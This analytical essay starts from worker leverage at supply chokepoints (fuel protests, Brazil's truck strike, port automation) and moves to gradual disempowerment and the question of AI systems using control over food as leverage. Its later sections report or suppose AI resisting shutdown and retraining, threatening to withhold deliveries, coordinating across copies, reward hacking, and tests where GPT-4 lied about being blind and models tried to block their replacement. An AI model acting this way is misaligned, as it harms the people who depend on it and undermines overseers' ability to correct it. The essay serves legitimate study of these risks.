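On 7 September 2000 about 200 farmers and truckers met at a livestock market in North Wales to discuss the price of fuel. Someone suggested blockading the Stanlow oil refinery, and they left for it that night without knowing which gate to block. In *Explaining the Fuel Protests*, Doherty, Paterson and colleagues report that around 150 people started the protest and that only a few thousand took part across the country.

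Petrol ran short within three days. Filling stations held little stock because oil companies delivered it just in time, and drivers worsened the shortage by filling their tanks. Continuity Forum's *Fuel Crisis Report* dates nationwide panic buying to 9 September, and by the next day more than 3,000 filling stations had closed, according to Commercial Motor's *time line*. Protesters had closed most refineries by 12 September, though the two chronologies disagree on whether it was six of eight or seven of nine.

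The fuel shortage then threatened food supplies. The head of the supermarket chain Sainsbury's wrote to the prime minister, Tony Blair, that its stocks would run out in "days rather than weeks", according to The Independent's *Protesters give Blair 60 day ultimatum*. A company that delivered food to supermarkets expected most of its trucks to run out of fuel by the end of the day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Rough road ahead for Britain's prime minister*. The protesters began to go home on 13 September, so we don't know how long the food would have lasted.

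The protesters' vehicles did little of the blocking. At Stanlow they moved their tractors and lorries off the road after six hours, but fuel stayed in the refinery because the tanker drivers did not want to pass the pickets. Oil companies and unions reported 183 cases of intimidation, though police made only two arrests during the September protests. The oil companies did not press the drivers to go out, and some let the protesters use their canteens and toilets. Doherty and colleagues point out that lower fuel duty would have helped these companies sell more petrol. Police tended to see the protesters as ordinary people with a grievance, and treated them more gently than they treated environmental activists at refineries.

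The protesters demanded a cut of 26 pence a litre in fuel duty and gave the government 60 days. The government cut the annual tax on trucks and made small cuts to diesel duty. A second protest in November failed. By then the government had threatened to use the army to move fuel, police controlled the route of the protesters' convoy, and the farmers and truckers had fallen out. About 500 people walked to the final rally in London.

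### Brazil's truckers in 2018

On 21 May 2018 Brazilian truckers parked across highways to protest the price of diesel. The figure in the title of Truck News' *600,000 Brazilian truckers are back to work after week-long strike paralyzes country* may not be a count of strikers, because one truckers' association claimed the same number of members. By the fourth day some areas had severe shortages of food and fuel, according to Prothom Alo's *Brazil close to paralysis as truckers strike*. After a week shops were quickly running out of perishable food, and truckers were still blocking nearly 600 roads, according to DW's *Brazil lowers fuel prices as truckers' strike continues* (2018).

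Brazil's truckers' strike hurt farms before it hurt most shoppers. Kreter, Souza Junior and colleagues explain in *Impactos Iniciais da greve dos caminhoneiros no Setor Agropecuário* that Brazilian poultry and pig farms keep little feed and get a delivery every three to five days. An industry association reported that 64 million chicks and adult birds died for lack of feed. Dairy farms can chill milk for up to two days, but the largest dairy companies collected none for five days. Farmers threw away 280 million litres. Many also fed their cows less, and Kreter and colleagues expected milk yields to take one to two months to recover, although the strike had lasted less than two weeks.

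The truckers won much more than the British protesters had. The state oil company cut diesel prices by 10 percent on the third day, but the truckers continued their strike. Union leaders accepted a better offer on the fourth day, but many truckers ignored the deal. On the seventh day President Michel Temer offered to cut the price of diesel by 0.46 reais a litre, or about 13 percent, for 60 days. The offer also included minimum freight rates and an exemption from some tolls, and was expected to cost about 10 billion reais by the end of the year, according to Argus Media's *Brazil cuts diesel prices, truck strike ending*. The head of the oil company resigned soon after the strike.

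As in Britain, businesses that wanted the same thing helped the protesters. Federal police opened dozens of inquiries into whether trucking companies had organised part of the stoppage. If they had, part of the leverage belonged to employers.

The rest of the country paid for the concessions. The finance ministry estimated the damage to the economy at 15 billion reais, according to the news site Cleber Toledo. The government also cut 160 million reais from health spending to help pay for the cheaper diesel. In a poll cited by Congresso em Foco, 87 percent of Brazilians supported the strike, but 59 percent thought the government's announced measures would do people more harm than good.

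### What American dockworkers did with their leverage

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts used a three-day strike in October 2024 to protect their ability to strike again. The resulting contract with their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years, reaching $54 in October 2026. It covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

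The *Master Contract* of USMX, the employers' group, bans "fully-automated" terminals and cargo-handling equipment until 30 September 2030. It defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so a crane that moves by itself while one person supervises it might not count. Other clauses close some of that gap by restricting remotely operated cranes. Ports may not use them to load and unload ships. Ports may use them to stack containers, but a union member has to control the movements, with at least one operator per crane while the port is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

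The union can delay most other technology but cannot veto it. An employer has to negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. If they disagree, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. An employer who breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and the union may withhold labour if the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* contrasts this with a terminal in Long Beach, California, where driverless trucks and cranes have entirely replaced human operators.

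Port operators argue that American ports are falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam and Singapore, according to Fortune (2025). If they are right, importers and their customers bear some of the cost. But the ban may be worth more to the union than the pay rise, because operators who could run a terminal without its members would have little reason to offer them another 62 percent in 2030.

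### Positional power

Sociologists use the term "positional power" for the bargaining power that workers get from working at a chokepoint, as distinct from having a scarce skill or a strong union. Suppose a distribution centre with 400 workers supplies 100 shops, each with 40 workers. A strike by 400 shop workers would close ten shops, while a strike by the 400 warehouse workers would leave all 100 shops without food, even though picking cases takes no more skill than stacking shelves.

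Perrone (1983), in *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike*, used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how badly a strike in one Italian industry would disrupt the rest. Workers in disruptive positions had somewhat higher wages but were hardly more likely to strike, according to New Politics' *Labor Power and Strategy*. This fits bargaining theory, in which the stronger side can get better terms without a stoppage. Strike counts are therefore a poor measure of how much leverage workers have or are losing. *Structural Leverage at Work*, a conference paper from August 2026, extends the method from industries to occupations in the United States, which should make it easier to distinguish the leverage of truck drivers from that of trucking companies' office staff.

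A strategic position is not enough on its own to give workers bargaining power, as Fox-Hodess argues in *No Magic Bullet*. The paper disputes the view of the historian John Womack, who advises unions to concentrate on technically strategic jobs. The British fuel protests of 2000 support Fox-Hodess. The refineries were just as important in November as in September, but by November the protesters had lost the element of surprise, their unity and the tolerance of the police. The comparison is imperfect because in November they drove a convoy to London instead of returning to the refineries.

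The law can also limit how much bargaining power workers gain from controlling a chokepoint. Winant (2024), in *Labor Power and Strategy*, discusses an American case in which concrete drivers went on strike with wet concrete still in their trucks. The Supreme Court let the company sue their union for the loss. The ruling depended on the fact that the drivers had loaded the trucks before striking, so it does not forbid every strike that lets food spoil. But a union could expect a lawsuit if its members went on strike and left chilled chicken on a loading dock.

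### Coal miners and the vote

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that industrial countries' dependence on coal helped workers win the vote, pensions and social insurance. In the late nineteenth century, coal reached cities and factories along a small number of railways and canals, so miners, railway workers and dockers could together cut off most of a country's energy. Oil then weakened these workers because producing the same energy took fewer of them, pumps moved the oil through pipelines, and a tanker could sail to another port if dockers went on strike.

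The history only partly fits Mitchell's theory. Britain had given the vote to about 60 percent of men by 1884, before its first national coal strike, and Finland introduced universal suffrage in 1906 with hardly any coal industry. Coal also powered authoritarian states. Victor Seow's *Carbon Technocracy* follows a giant coal mine in Manchuria that served a Japanese colonial administration and then Chinese governments, none of which gave its miners much say. Oil did not always make workers powerless either, since striking oil workers helped bring down the Shah of Iran in 1979. Mitchell does not claim that coal was sufficient for democracy, and workers' ability to stop the coal supply was probably one cause among several.

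British miners eventually lost this power while the country still burned plenty of coal. Before the strike of 1984–85, the government built up large stocks at power stations, which let it maintain the electricity supply for almost a year until the miners gave in. Stocks that would protect a city if an operator cut off supplies can also help an employer or government outlast a strike.

### When machines can keep working

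Automation can reduce workers' bargaining power before it removes any jobs. Suppose a warehouse earns 100 a month before it pays its pickers, who could earn 40 elsewhere during a strike. With an even split of the gain, Nash's solution gives:

pickers' pay = (100 + 40 − what the warehouse earns during a strike) / 2

| What the warehouse earns during a strike | Pickers' pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70 |
| 20 | 60 |
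| 40 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 |

Once machines can bring in 60 without the pickers, the pickers can't bargain for more than they could earn elsewhere, even if they are all still at work and the warehouse earns more with them than without them.

Driverless tankers would also have weakened the British protest, because the blockade worked mainly through drivers' hesitation to pass the pickets. Protesters could still have stood in the road, since a driverless truck has to stop for people, but the police can remove people from a road more easily than they can make a frightened driver go to work. The oil companies alone would have decided whether to keep the fuel inside.

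Automation shifts the power to stop supply to the operator. In a warehouse that people run, managers who want to cut off a city need staff to carry out the order, and the staff have families in that city. Some would refuse, and others would tell a newspaper. In a fully automated warehouse, a few people with the right passwords could cut off the city themselves. Automation therefore protects the operator from its workers, but the public loses the protection it had when workers could refuse or expose such an order.

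A small group of technicians may gain. If 20 technicians replace 500 pickers and can stop the building just as completely, each has 25 times as large a share of any leverage that remains. The ILA seems to have foreseen this, because its contract reserves the repair of cranes and other equipment for its members even if the power source changes. But machines may run for days after the technicians stop work, which gives the operator time to fly in replacements or have the manufacturer fix faults remotely. A group of 20 is also unlikely to bargain for much beyond its own pay, whereas mass unions used strikes to win gains for non-members too.

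The public gains from automation. A Brazilian dairy farmer with driverless collection trucks would not have had to pour away five days of milk. Machines can also do jobs that employers struggle to fill, such as milking or deboning chickens. And leverage over food is not inherently democratic, because truckers can use a chokepoint for popular or unpopular causes. Blair objected that yielding to the blockade would go against democratic principle, and a few thousand people were indeed trying to overrule an elected government on tax.

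For now, drivers keep most of their power because people still drive nearly all trucks. But unions are already defending that power in court. In 2026, the Teamsters sued over California's rules for driverless trucks.

### From lost leverage to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning from truckers to everyone. By gradual disempowerment they mean the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace people in them. Nobody has to seize power, and the AI systems involved may do exactly what their owners ask. The argument runs as follows:

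1. Large institutions mostly serve people today, though imperfectly. People steer them on purpose, by voting, shopping and striking. Institutions also need people, as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and cannot function for long if too many of them stop cooperating.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of these roles. Companies and states that keep people in them lose ground to rivals that don't.
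3. Institutions therefore need people less. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content, and a police force made of machines has no members who might refuse an order.
4. The deliberate ways of steering weaken too. A strike costs an employer nothing if machines can do the work, and people without wages have less money to direct the economy by what they buy.
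5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder to pass laws that would slow the replacement.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them, possibly for good.

Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and that consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Businesses in such an economy can't ignore people, because people do most of the work and most of the buying.

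The best evidence for the third step comes from states that live on oil or other resource income, which political scientists call rentier states. Their governments can pay for an army and buy the loyalty of powerful families without taxing most citizens, and many of them are autocracies. But scholars disagree about whether resource income is the cause. Michael Ross finds that oil makes authoritarian governments more durable. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over many decades, found no general tendency for resource income to produce dictatorship. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Resource income may help autocracies survive more than it weakens democracies, in which case today's democracies would have somewhat less to fear.

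Being needed has also not always protected people from mistreatment. In 1932–33 the Soviet government took grain from Ukrainian farmers whose labour it needed, and millions starved. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have done terrible things while depending on people, but argue that this dependence still set a limit, because a system that failed to support its people eventually collapsed. The limit did not help those who died before it was reached, but a system that could run without people would not face even that limit.

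### Rich without influence, or outbid for food

In relative disempowerment, one of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but have less and less influence over what the economy does. They would eat well, and groceries might be cheaper than ever, but they would have no way to insist that this continue. An outside observer might see no problem, just as a supplier's power over its customers is hard to see while deliveries keep coming.

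In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is still growing. Machines and people compete for some of the same things, above all land and energy. Suppose the supply of energy is fixed at 100 units a year and goes to buyers in proportion to what they spend:

| | People spend | Automated companies spend | Price per unit | Units people get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
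| At first | 80 | 20 | 1 | 80 |
| Later | 160 | 1,440 | 16 | 10 |

People spend twice as much as before and get one eighth as much. Farms, cold stores and kitchens would all have to pay the higher price. Supply chains for human needs might then decay without anyone attacking them, as companies found better-paying customers and stopped maintaining the mills, refrigerated trucks and rural roads that only people needed. Meanwhile, entertainment and advice could become almost free.

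The example is harsher than reality because it assumes supply is fixed. Companies that need more energy will build power stations, and cheap machine labour should make building them easier. Land fits the assumption better, since nobody can make much more of it, but landowners gain when its price rises. Whether people go hungry depends heavily on who owns the farmland and power stations at the start. A family with no property and no wages would struggle to afford food long before the average person did.

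### Critch's web of automated companies

In 2021 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, published a story on the forum LessWrong about how this could happen company by company. AI tools first help managers and then replace them. The automated companies work so fast that they prefer to trade with each other, and before long they supply one another with everything they need, from raw materials to transport. Critch calls this a production web. People notice that something is wrong but cannot agree on when to stop the companies. By the time they are certain, they depend so heavily on the companies' facilities for basic needs that shutting them down would be a disaster. The companies keep producing and gradually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

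Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the state and culture, while Critch concentrates on industry. Critch's story also gives dependence on food a more specific role, since people cannot switch off the system that feeds them. This dependence gives the system's operator bargaining power that deters a shutdown, even if no company makes threats or wants anything in return.

A real production web would be hard to complete. The companies would need automated mines, chip factories and repair crews, and would have to replace every supplier that still employed people. As long as one essential step depended on human work, its workers could halt the whole web. Critch later estimated a chance of about 50 percent that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, a figure Kulveit and colleagues quote. The estimate is a personal judgement, not based on a model, and few researchers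 have published figures this high for this route to extinction.

### Owners, voters and helpful machines

Critics point to several groups, including owners, who might keep food reaching people whose labour is no longer needed. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by Zvi, reads the economist Tyler Cowen's response to the paper as assuming that people will own AI systems and therefore control them. The owners of an automated grocery chain would still want profits, and they could still make them by selling food to hungry people with money.

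Zvi replies that owners will hand over decisions because those who insist on approving everything will lose to those who don't. Ownership may also erode. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost their dominance to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats did not starve, so the example is better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment. A more basic problem with the objection is that many people own almost nothing and, if owners stay in control, will depend on them instead of on the machines.

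Voters may be a stronger safeguard, because they could tax automated companies and use the money to buy everyone food. Most retired people do no paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. Zvi, who otherwise thinks the paper understates the danger, also doubts that people's representation depends on paying tax, since many citizens who pay little income tax can vote.

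Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution would make people dependent on the state instead. Citizens who live on payments from a government that does not need them have to hope that it stays generous, and the government gains leverage over them. Pensioners have never been in quite that position, because workers expect to retire too and would object to seeing pensioners starve. Nobody has tested what happens when almost the whole population lives on transfers. But feeding people takes a small part of a rich economy's output, and that part should shrink as the economy grows. A government would need only a little goodwill to keep feeding people, much less than it would need to share power.

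AI systems that reliably do what people want might help too. A household's AI could spot a harmful change in the law, explain it and find other people willing to oppose it. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their own proposals, but they argue that the overall result could still be bad even if every system followed its instructions. A trucking company's AI might accept the highest bid for each load, as instructed, and so carry cooling equipment to a data centre instead of goods to a village shop. The shop's own AI could explain the problem, but the shop still might not have the money to outbid the data centre.

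Another doubt is how much influence ordinary people have to lose. In a 2014 study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that average citizens had little independent effect on what the government did, after accounting for the preferences of the rich and of organised groups. If that is right, either being needed as workers gives people less political influence than the argument supposes, or that influence works through organised groups such as unions. In the second case, the loss of strikes would be more serious, because strikes are one of the few ways people without money have made themselves hard to ignore.

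Work published in 2026 has mostly added detail about how this loss happens. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance, Circa 2049* describes a loop in which people hand decisions to machines because people are slower, lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, and become less able to resist handing over more. A warehouse that loses its last trained pickers is a small example. Mohseni's point about chokepoints also applies to any work that automated companies still needed from people, who would get little for it unless they could withhold it together.

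## Whether AI systems could use the leverage themselves

An AI system that ran a city's food supply might threaten to stop deliveries unless people gave it something. Even without a threat, people might keep a faulty or harmful system running because shutting it down would disrupt deliveries too badly. This second danger is probably nearer, because it could arise with much simpler software that people depend on but that cannot bargain.

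### When stopping costs too much

Suppose the software that allocates a city's food may have a fault, such as ignoring safety recalls. The fault has probability p of causing harm H, and stopping the software costs C. If stopping would prevent all of the harm, it pays when the expected harm is greater than the cost:

p × H > C, which means p > C / H

With H = 1,000, the threshold depends on how badly the city needs the software:

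| Cost of stopping (C) | Stopping pays if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 1 (a fallback works almost as well) | 0.1% |
| 100 (the fallback is poor) | 10% |
| 300 (the invented city's loss from a month without food) | 30% |
| 1,000 | No probability is high enough |

The software is equally dangerous in every row. Only the city's dependence on it changes.

A higher threshold also means people need stronger evidence before they act. Suppose engineers think there is a 1 percent chance that the software will cause the harm. If stopping it causes a loss of 1, they should stop it immediately. If stopping it causes a loss of 100, they should leave it running until they find evidence that is at least 11 times as likely to appear when the danger is real as when it is not.

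The city is acting rationally when it tolerates a 9 percent risk, because stopping would do more harm than continuing is expected to do. If it made a mistake, it did so earlier, when it let the fallback decline without counting the risks it would later have to tolerate.

The loss from a shutdown also depends on how long the software stays off. A city with five days of food might be able to pause it for two days with a loss of 2, so a 0.2 percent chance of harm would justify a short inspection. A long holding time therefore helps a city deal with faults as well as threats.

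Stopping may not prevent all of the harm. If bad food has already reached half the shops, so that a shutdown would prevent only half the harm, the probability of harm needed to justify stopping doubles from 10 to 20 percent. The operator may also bear only part of the harm. If stopping would cost a company 100 and it would have to pay for only a tenth of the 1,000 in harm, it would gain nothing by stopping even if it were certain of the harm.

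In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI tends to become harder to stop using, even if nobody sets out to make it so. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind companies that allow it. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more of it to keep up. The systems begin with emails and office tasks and end up running supply chains too complex for any person to manage. People lose the skills to take over, and essential infrastructure can no longer work without the systems. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these systems to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

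They offer this as a forecast and do not measure how fast the cost rises. The comparison with the grid is also less discouraging than it sounds, because engineers regularly disconnect a power station or a line for repair while the rest keeps running. A food system that people could stop one warehouse at a time would have a much lower threshold than one they had to stop all at once.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how control over a system can weaken while the formal right to stop it stays intact. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to switch off the machines but be unable to do so because it has no workable alternative. They think this can be avoided if people keep independent fallbacks and the expertise to run them. They also point out that switching off one machine may not stop a process that runs on many machines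 in several organisations. They list conditions that make intervention possible, including finding the source of the problem, having the authority to act and being able to isolate the faulty part, but give no way to measure any of them.

A service that few people depend on is much easier to stop. Suppose several taxis in a city's small driverless fleet drive into closed roads. Officials could ban the fleet before anyone was hurt, because passengers could take a bus, call another taxi or drive themselves. If the same cars carried most of the city's commuters, a ban would disrupt far more people's travel, and officials might not act until someone was hurt.

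If the driverless taxis crashed less often than human drivers, a ban would also move some passengers to a more dangerous ride. Stopping useful software usually does harm of this kind, which should be counted in C.

### What an AI system would need to make a threat

An AI system has leverage of its own only if it pursues something its operator does not want. If a company tells its software to stop deliveries until a city pays, the leverage belongs to the company, just as it would if human staff carried out the order.

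Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein set out three requirements for a serious conflict between people and AI systems in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). The systems need goals that conflict with people's, the ability to predict what others will do and plan around it, and enough power to have some chance of winning.

Conflicting goals can arise by accident because developers train AI systems with rewards that only roughly match what they want. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a program trained to steer a boat in a video game. Its developers rewarded it for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. An ordering program rewarded for reducing waste might similarly learn to leave shops half empty. That would be harmful, but it would not be a threat, because the program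 would not be offering to fill the shelves in return for anything.

A system that plans ahead may have a reason to resist being switched off or having its goals changed, whatever those goals are, because it cannot achieve most goals if someone does either. Control over food could help it resist, even if its goals had nothing to do with food.

The system would also need to be able to withhold enough food, and few systems could in late 2026. When Albert Heijn's shops lost their ordering software, they still sold at least three quarters of their usual amount that week because people moved the food without it. An AI system that controlled only the ordering could disrupt a chain's supply of fresh food for some days, but it could not stop staff from loading trucks.

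An AI system that stopped deliveries to win a concession would then have to restore them, and people would have to let it. A company that cuts off a customer can settle the dispute with a contract that a court will enforce. People would have little reason to trust an AI system's promise not to stop deliveries again, and a strong reason to replace it as soon as they could. The system could therefore expect little from a deal that people could later undo, so a threat would be more likely to win a one-time concession than lasting benefits.

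Competition limits the leverage of AI systems as it limits that of farmers. If the system at one chain stopped deliveries, shoppers would go to other chains, so several systems would have to stop together. Systems from different developers, used by rival grocers, have no obvious reason to do that. But Salib and Goldstein point out that many copies of one system could act as a single decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate. Unlike the farmers in the National Farmers Organization, the copies might not need persuading. This is a reason to worry if competing chains use the same system, though copies used by different companies, with different instructions and data, may not act alike.

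*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* suggests how wider cooperation among AI systems might develop. They could begin with small joint actions, such as strikes at companies that use AI workers. Later they might pool money for research that benefits them all, vote on common decisions, and set up tax-funded forces to protect one another. Goldstein, who wrote the paper, offers this as a possible path and does not estimate how likely it is. The early steps would warn people, since a strike is hard to hide from the employer.

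The threat would have to be believable too. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that people cannot, though it mainly covers bargaining between such systems. A program could in principle bind itself to stop deliveries if people refused its terms. But people could trust that commitment only if they could check the program, and they understand little of how present AI systems reach their decisions, so a city official would have trouble telling a binding commitment from a bluff.

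### What the machines need from people

An AI system that stopped a city's food supply would need people to keep it running during the stoppage. People own, power, cool and repair the computers it runs on, so they could respond by withholding electricity, cooling or repairs.

| Need | Who provides it now | When the loss would matter | What would have to work without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power companies and fuel suppliers | At once, or when the generators run out of fuel | Fuel supply, power stations and repair of power lines |
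| Repairs | Technicians at data centres | Probably within weeks or months, as parts fail | Robots that can replace parts and repair each other |
| Chips | A few factories and their many suppliers | After years, as old chips wear out | Mines, chemical plants, chip factories and the makers of their equipment |
| Legal standing | Owners, banks and courts | When the system has to buy something or enforce a deal | New laws, or an economy in which machines need no courts |

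To carry out a short threat, an AI system only has to outlast the people it is threatening. If a city has food for five days, the supply of new chips is irrelevant to a week-long dispute. Electricity matters much more. If the system's data centre has generator fuel for two days, and people cut off its power and block fuel deliveries, the system goes down three days before the city runs out of food.

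Cutting the power helps only if people can then feed themselves without the system. If the same data centre runs every warehouse in the city, switching it off would prolong the stoppage they wanted to end. The disruption from a shutdown therefore matters when a system makes a threat, as well as when it is faulty. Unless people had a fallback to rely on while they waited, they would have a strong reason not to switch the system off, even though they could.

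The machines' dependence on people also doesn't give every person leverage over them. If two hundred technicians could each replace a failed part, one who refused would make no difference. As with Mohseni's chokepoints, the technicians would have to act together. A power company that supplies the whole data centre would have much more leverage.

An AI system would find it very difficult to end its dependence on people altogether. Repair robots need spare parts, and chip factories need chemicals and machines from many specialised suppliers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe Taiwan as central to the production of AI chips, so a disruption on that one island could interrupt the supply. An AI system that had automated its power and repairs but not its chip production could last for years, but it would eventually need people.

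Current law puts AI systems in a weak bargaining position. Salib and Goldstein explain that an AI system is the property of the company that made it. It cannot make an enforceable contract or keep what it earns. The owner may delete it, retrain it or forbid it to deal with anyone else. If an AI system won a financial concession from a city, it would have no bank account to receive the money and could not go to court to claim it. It could try to work through a person or a company, but it would depend on them to keep their side of the deal.

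### Fearon's theory of war

A stoppage that would hurt both sides should give both a reason to settle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon studied the same puzzle in wars between states, asking why rational states ever fight when war destroys things they could have divided.

In the model, A and B are in dispute over resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability w, but the war destroys a share d of the resources:

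A's expected share from war = w × (1 − d)

B's expected share from war = (1 − w) × (1 − d)

If A and B are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources, each can expect 0.4 of the original total from fighting. Both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 0.4. If A's chance of winning falls to 30 percent, A can expect 0.24 from war and B 0.56, and avoiding war still saves 0.2 for them to divide. As in Nash's theory, what each side would get without a deal sets the least it will accept.

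*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises Fearon's two main reasons why the sides may fight anyway. Each side has private information about its strength and determination and an incentive to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit to a deal. Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between people and AI systems.

Suppose d is a fifth and each side believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each then expects 0.56 from war and will accept no less, but their demands total 1.12, more than there is to share. No agreement can satisfy both sides whenever their estimates add up to more than 125 percent. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreement. Scores on AI tests do not translate into a chance of winning a conflict, there have been no earlier conflicts to learn from, and people and machines may analyse the same evidence differently.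 People may also assume that AI systems will always be obedient, and so see nothing to bargain about.

In a dispute over food, an AI system that ran a city's ordering would have data on the city's stock, but officials might not know whether the system could keep the warehouses shut. If they were too confident that it couldn't, they could refuse a deal and find out they were wrong only after several days without deliveries.

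The commitment problem arises because AI systems are becoming more capable. Suppose people would have a 70 percent chance of winning a conflict this year, but AI systems would have a 70 percent chance in each of the following five years. Each year's resources are worth 1, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them. If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 6 = 3.36. If they make peace, they could get at most all of this year's resources and 0.44 in each later year, because the AI systems would fight rather than accept less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. People would therefore do better to fight now, since peace would give them at most 3.2.

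A believable promise by the AI systems to give people 60 percent every year would solve the problem. People would get 3.6 and the AI systems 2.4, compared with 3.36 and 1.44 from war. But the systems would gain by breaking the promise once they were stronger. The invented city has the same problem when it renews its contract with the food operator.

Some concessions would themselves shift bargaining power. Goldstein discusses off-switches, which people want and a planning system may resist. A system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, so compromise is hard. If a city in a food dispute asked for one manually run warehouse, granting the request would give the city both food and a stronger position in the next negotiation.

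Goldstein also asks what would keep a conflict limited once it began. In wars between people, each side often holds back because the other can respond in kind, for example by bombing its cities. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and they do not eat, so people could not respond in kind to a cut in food. The nearest equivalent is cutting electricity, but that would also harm people, so the threat of it is a poor basis for mutual restraint.

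### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some legal rights, mainly to make people safer. They represent the present situation with a simple game:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| People leave AI systems alone | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

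For humans, "attack" includes shutting a system down or retraining it, while for AI systems it means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threats of punishment do not deter a system that already expects its owner to delete it, because it has nothing more to lose.

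The game leaves out dependence on food. Suppose people would also lose food worth 3,000 if they shut down the AI systems. People would then get 2,000 from attacking peaceful systems and 3,000 from leaving them alone. Dependence would therefore protect the systems, but they would still gain by attacking people.

A contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to attack each other would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it after an attack. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. A system might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a side could take 5,000 by attacking. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, and after 1,667 trades each has earned more than that.

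This calculation values future trades as highly as present ones. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and say that discounting would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth slightly less than the one before, by a constant discount factor δ, the total can't exceed 3 / (1 − δ), however long trading continues. That limit is above 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. For two sides that trade every day, this means each must value a gain a year away at at least about 80 percent of the same gain today. If they trade once a week, the figure is about 97 percent. The numbers are only illustrative, but the argument depends on patient traders, frequent trades or large gains from each trade.

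Even then, peace is not certain, because a side that expects the other to attack still does better to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help with this too, by showing that people intend to cooperate.

Trade keeps the peace only while people have something useful to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to offer even if machines did every job better. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI system that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing time for more valuable work. The argument fails if the system is short of energy, because people need energy too, and the system would do better to take the power supply and leave them without it. This is a serious weakness when applied to food, since farms,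 refrigerators and trucks all use energy.

The proposal could also allow AI systems to become a new kind of food operator. An AI system that can own property and sign contracts could lawfully buy a warehouse, pay a power company and hire technicians. It would have future profits to protect, which usually stops a company from cutting off its customers, but it would also have fewer of the weaknesses that now make its threats hard to carry out. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make some systems more powerful, and they would attach duties such as disclosing how the systems use computing power and not investing in weapons or political influence. A ban on owning a large share of a city's food supply would fit the same reasoning.

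Much of the evidence that trade promotes peace comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. In one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings may not carry over to AI systems, because the people studied had similar needs and none could copy themselves or become much more capable within a year.

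Critics can also object to the idea of bargaining itself. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Will AI and humanity go to war* compares an AI disaster to a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate, and doubts that ants would gain much from learning to negotiate with humans. Goldstein partly agrees and limits the argument to systems about as powerful as humans, because a far stronger system could win with almost no losses. The hurricane comparison also fits systems that are too simple to bargain. A faulty ordering program will not respond to an offer, so what matters is whether people can stop it without unacceptable harm.

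The models also treat humanity as one player and AI systems as another. In a real food stoppage, the grocery company, its rivals, the city and the software developer would all want different things. A rival chain might profit from the stoppage, and the developer might be the only party able to end it. These divisions could help an AI system by splitting its opponents, or defeat it because shoppers could buy food elsewhere.

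### What models have done in tests

In tests, AI systems have lied and made threats. Salib and Goldstein describe a safety test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 needed a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines, and falsely told the person that it was blind. They also cite tests in which models tried to prevent their replacement by systems with different goals.

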